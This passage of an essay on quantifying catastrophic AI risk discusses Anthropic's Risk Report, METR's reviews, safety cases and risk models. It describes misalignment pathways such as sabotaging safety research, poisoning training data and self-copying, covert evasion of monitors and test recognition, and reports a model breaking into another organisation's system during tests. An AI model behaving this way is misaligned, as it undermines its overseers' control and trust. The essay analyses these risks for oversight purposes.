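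These times measure the effort needed to find a bypass, and we can't convert them into a probability of harm without knowing how many people are searching and how long they are willing to spend. They also apply only to the first discovery, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and later attackers then need almost no time. Developers can block the jailbreak once they learn about it, which limits the damage from frequent, recoverable harms. For a harm like the national blackout, they would have to find and block it before anyone used it.

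## What developers of frontier models claim about risk, and on what evidence

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually argue that the risk is low without giving the number the grid's regulator would expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a detailed example, assesses the models Anthropic had on July 15. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall.

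One chapter covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The fear is that a model with broad access inside a company or government might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Such tampering is harder to observe than a blackout, because a model could weaken a piece of safety research this year and the harm might come years later from a different model.

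### The meaning of "low"

Anthropic rates this risk "low". In February it said "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and in August it said the evidence might still support that rating.

The wording dates from a 2025 trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They meant that the models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Because this explains "very low" with another unquantified term, "significant", one reader could take the risk to be one in 100 and another one in a million without misreading it. The ratings are more useful for comparing successive reports, and by that measure Anthropic has become less reassured.

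### How Anthropic argues for the rating

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden code flaws that help future misaligned models, poisoned training data, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It then divides misalignment into kinds and rates each part of the risk separately.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail |
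|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, present only in some situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Low |

The parts of each row are meant to be multiplied, but they are stated in words, which can't be. In the second row, suppose such misalignment would lead to catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, and that they would stop it 60% of the time. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the risk is one in 250. If it means one in 10,000, the risk is one in 25,000. Both figures fit the rating and are far above the one in a million on the grid certificate.

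Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice, although Anthropic became less sure of this argument after a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also judged it somewhat unlikely that training had made these particular models misaligned in this way. Its tests of the finished models did not reveal any such misalignment.

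Much of this evidence is that the models haven't been observed behaving badly, which is reassuring only if they can't hide bad behaviour. Anthropic's first claim is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If that claim is false, several of its other claims are weaker too. The chapter also includes a review by Claude, but a model that could deceive its monitors could also mislead people reading its review.

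Anthropic's case for its safeguards relies on a misaligned model probably making many attempts, some of them where monitors are watching, so that Anthropic would detect at least one and respond. If monitors catch half of all attempts, a model that tries ten times has less than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping notice. But it has an even chance of getting away with the first attempt, which may be enough to cause irreversible harm. Anthropic (2025) conceded in the full text of its pilot report that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions than about plans requiring long, reliable and undetected work. In its latest report, Anthropic deals with irreversible threats separately and argues that its safeguards are likely to stop them as well.

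Other developers collect similar evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and "adversarial auditing", in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour. It discusses the weaknesses of each method, including the chance that a model recognises a test. These methods can measure how often a model misbehaves in the situations examined, but there is no observed frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened.

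### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

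Reviewers of Anthropic's report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods produced a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk was low and 60% of the time when it was high, a reader who initially saw a 10% chance of high risk should still see a chance of about 7% after reading the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

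It matters whether low capability or good safeguards keep the risk down, because models are becoming more capable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that ability or behaviour could change suddenly with scale. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

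METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's low risk rating, partly because of what Claude Opus 4 could not do and partly because of experience with earlier models. The following year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and called several of the supporting claims weak. It still agreed with the overall rating, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

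Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's real system in January. This was one of four intrusions during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. METR's statement was not wrong, because the intrusion happened in testing rather than public use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR.

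Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, but the number of transcripts overstates its strength, which depends on the share of real incidents the search would catch. Finding all four known incidents is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only 47% of real incidents.

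Safeguards can also be switched off without outsiders knowing. The Next Web found in the same risk report that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. A filter that stops 99.9% of the dangerous requests it checks has no effect on requests it doesn't check. Developers who report how strong a safeguard is therefore also need to report how much of the traffic it covers.

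### Putting a probability on a safety case

Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "the controller is safe enough to run the national grid". It then breaks this into claims that would together make it true, for example that the controller withstands every listed storm, that operators can take over in time, and that nobody can tamper with the sensors. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence such as a proof, a test or an inspection.

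A regulator could estimate how likely the whole argument is to be right by asking experts how confident they are in each of its lowest-level claims and combining the answers. If the argument needs ten claims and experts are 99% sure of each, multiplying gives about 90%, assuming the doubts are independent. Without that assumption, the regulator can add the ten 1% doubts to find that the chance of at least one claim being false is at most 10%.

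Adding the doubts about the ten claims gives a cautious estimate of the total doubt. But to keep that total within one in a million, the doubts must average no more than one in ten million, and no expert can judge a claim about people or software that finely. The regulator would also need to know the risk of a blackout if the argument is wrong, which is a term in Ord and colleagues' formula.

Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt much faster than a single line can, but, like safeguards, they help less if one weakness can defeat them all. Anthropic gives four reasons for expecting no pervasive misalignment, and they are different enough that together they support the claim better than any one would alone. However, a model with strong covert capabilities would undermine more than one of them.

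Some doubts have no obvious probability. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways cover nearly all of the risk. The evidence is largely that Anthropic looked carefully and found no others. An expert can assign that claim a 95% probability, but we have no record of similar lists to check whether experts are right 95% of the time when they do so.

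A safety case is still useful without an overall probability, because the developer has to write down what must be true for the model to be safe. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest part, as METR did with Opus 4.6, which they could not do with a bare statement that a model is safe.

### Risk models for misuse and loss of control

A second group of researchers starts from the harm and quantifies how an AI system might cause it. They follow the example of the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975 as the first large-scale estimate of this kind for nuclear accidents. Jackson and colleagues review efforts to adapt this approach to AI.

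Wisakanto and co-authors propose that assessors first search systematically for hazards by asking how a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, could each contribute to harm. The assessors consider damage the system could do by failing at a task as well as by succeeding at a harmful one. They then trace paths forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever would make it possible. Finally, they place each risk in a band on a report card and record their assumptions and uncertainties. Bands suit the evidence better than exact figures, but a system's risk can rise considerably within the same band.

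In the scenario-based approach of Murray and co-authors, modellers break a specific scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a company, into steps. Experts estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. Modellers can then represent how the steps are connected with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it.

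The connections can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that one in ten saboteurs who attack the grid is skilled, and that an attack has three steps: entering the network, taking over the breakers and keeping the operators out. A skilled saboteur has an 80% chance of completing each step and an unskilled one has 10%. The average chance at each step is 17%, and multiplying three of these gives 0.5%. A network that includes skill gives the right answer,

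0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.2%

which is more than ten times higher, because the saboteur who gets through the first step is probably a skilled one.

The same calculation ranks safeguards. Halving a skilled saboteur's chance of success at one step removes 49% of the risk, while doing the same for an unskilled one removes less than 1%. A regulator can use this ranking without knowing how many attacks there are, but it depends on what share of attackers are skilled. If only one in 1,000 were, stopping the unskilled ones would matter more. AI could also change the ranking by giving unskilled attackers new abilities, and the network shows at which step that help would be most dangerous.

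If experts' estimates of how often the grid will be attacked range from once a year to once every 10,000 years, the yearly risk of a blackout ranges from about 5% to five in a million. Even the lowest figure is above the limit for certification, and nobody has good enough records of attacks to narrow the range.

Uncertainty in the other inputs widens the range further. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four numbers, and the experts' range for each runs from a third of the middle value to three times it. If their errors are independent, the range for the product runs from roughly a ninth of its middle value to nine times it. If the four estimates are all too high or all too low, because the experts read the same reports or share an outlook, the product can be wrong by a factor of 81.

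Larger networks also need more judgements than experts can supply. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list both the computing and the difficulty of obtaining well-calibrated estimates as obstacles. A network, like a safety case, contains only the scenarios somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

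### Researchers' personal estimates

Some researchers state a probability without modeling the risk. In November 2026, RohanS, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, put the existential risk from misaligned AI above 10%, even if developers only ever build systems that behave roughly as intended on the vast majority of inputs. The danger would come from the remaining inputs. He gave himself a 20% chance of changing his mind within six months, and Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted the claim in the same discussion. Tegmark puts the probability of losing control at 90%.

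These personal estimates are compatible with Anthropic's "low" rating because they cover systems that nobody has built yet, while Anthropic was rating particular models in July 2026. Some of the estimates also don't specify a period. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, more than 500,000 times the limit Russell proposed.

A personal estimate of risk is what one person believes after weighing everything, including hunches that are hard to explain. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and give 1% and 50% without either making an arithmetic mistake. An estimate of 10% also doesn't mean "at most 10%", since the person who gives it may think a much higher figure is quite possible. A verified upper bound comes with stated assumptions and a method that others can check. It can be valid even if it matches nobody's personal estimate, because the bound may be loose,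 and someone can accept the derivation while doubting the assumptions.

High and low risk estimates carry different weight for a regulator. Suppose 99 of 100 equally credible experts see no risk in a system and one sees a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their average estimate is one in 1,000, a thousand times the grid limit. The regulator can't dismiss the lone expert without a reason, so a high estimate is enough to justify asking for more evidence. A low estimate isn't enough to justify approval, because confidence that a risk is below one in a million requires more than a hunch.

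Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months. She argues that AI systems might start to improve themselves, and that nobody knows whether this would suddenly produce systems able to overpower governments. If she is right, a bound based on today's models could be out of date before an auditor finished checking it.

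### What the new auditors will check

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. The reported terms cover staff, auditors and controls, but don't require the companies to estimate the probability of catastrophe or keep it below a set maximum.

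An audit of controls might have revealed much sooner that a filter was off or that a test was connected to the internet. But an auditor can confirm that a company runs its monitors every day without learning how many dangerous actions the monitors miss.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were doing a poor job. This seems right for judging how large the risk is, but an ordinary audit can already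 answer the simpler question of whether a filter was running.

METR's work so far illustrates how hard publication is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter had no redactions, but it was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report.

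METR's evaluators had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but the redactions mean that readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust.
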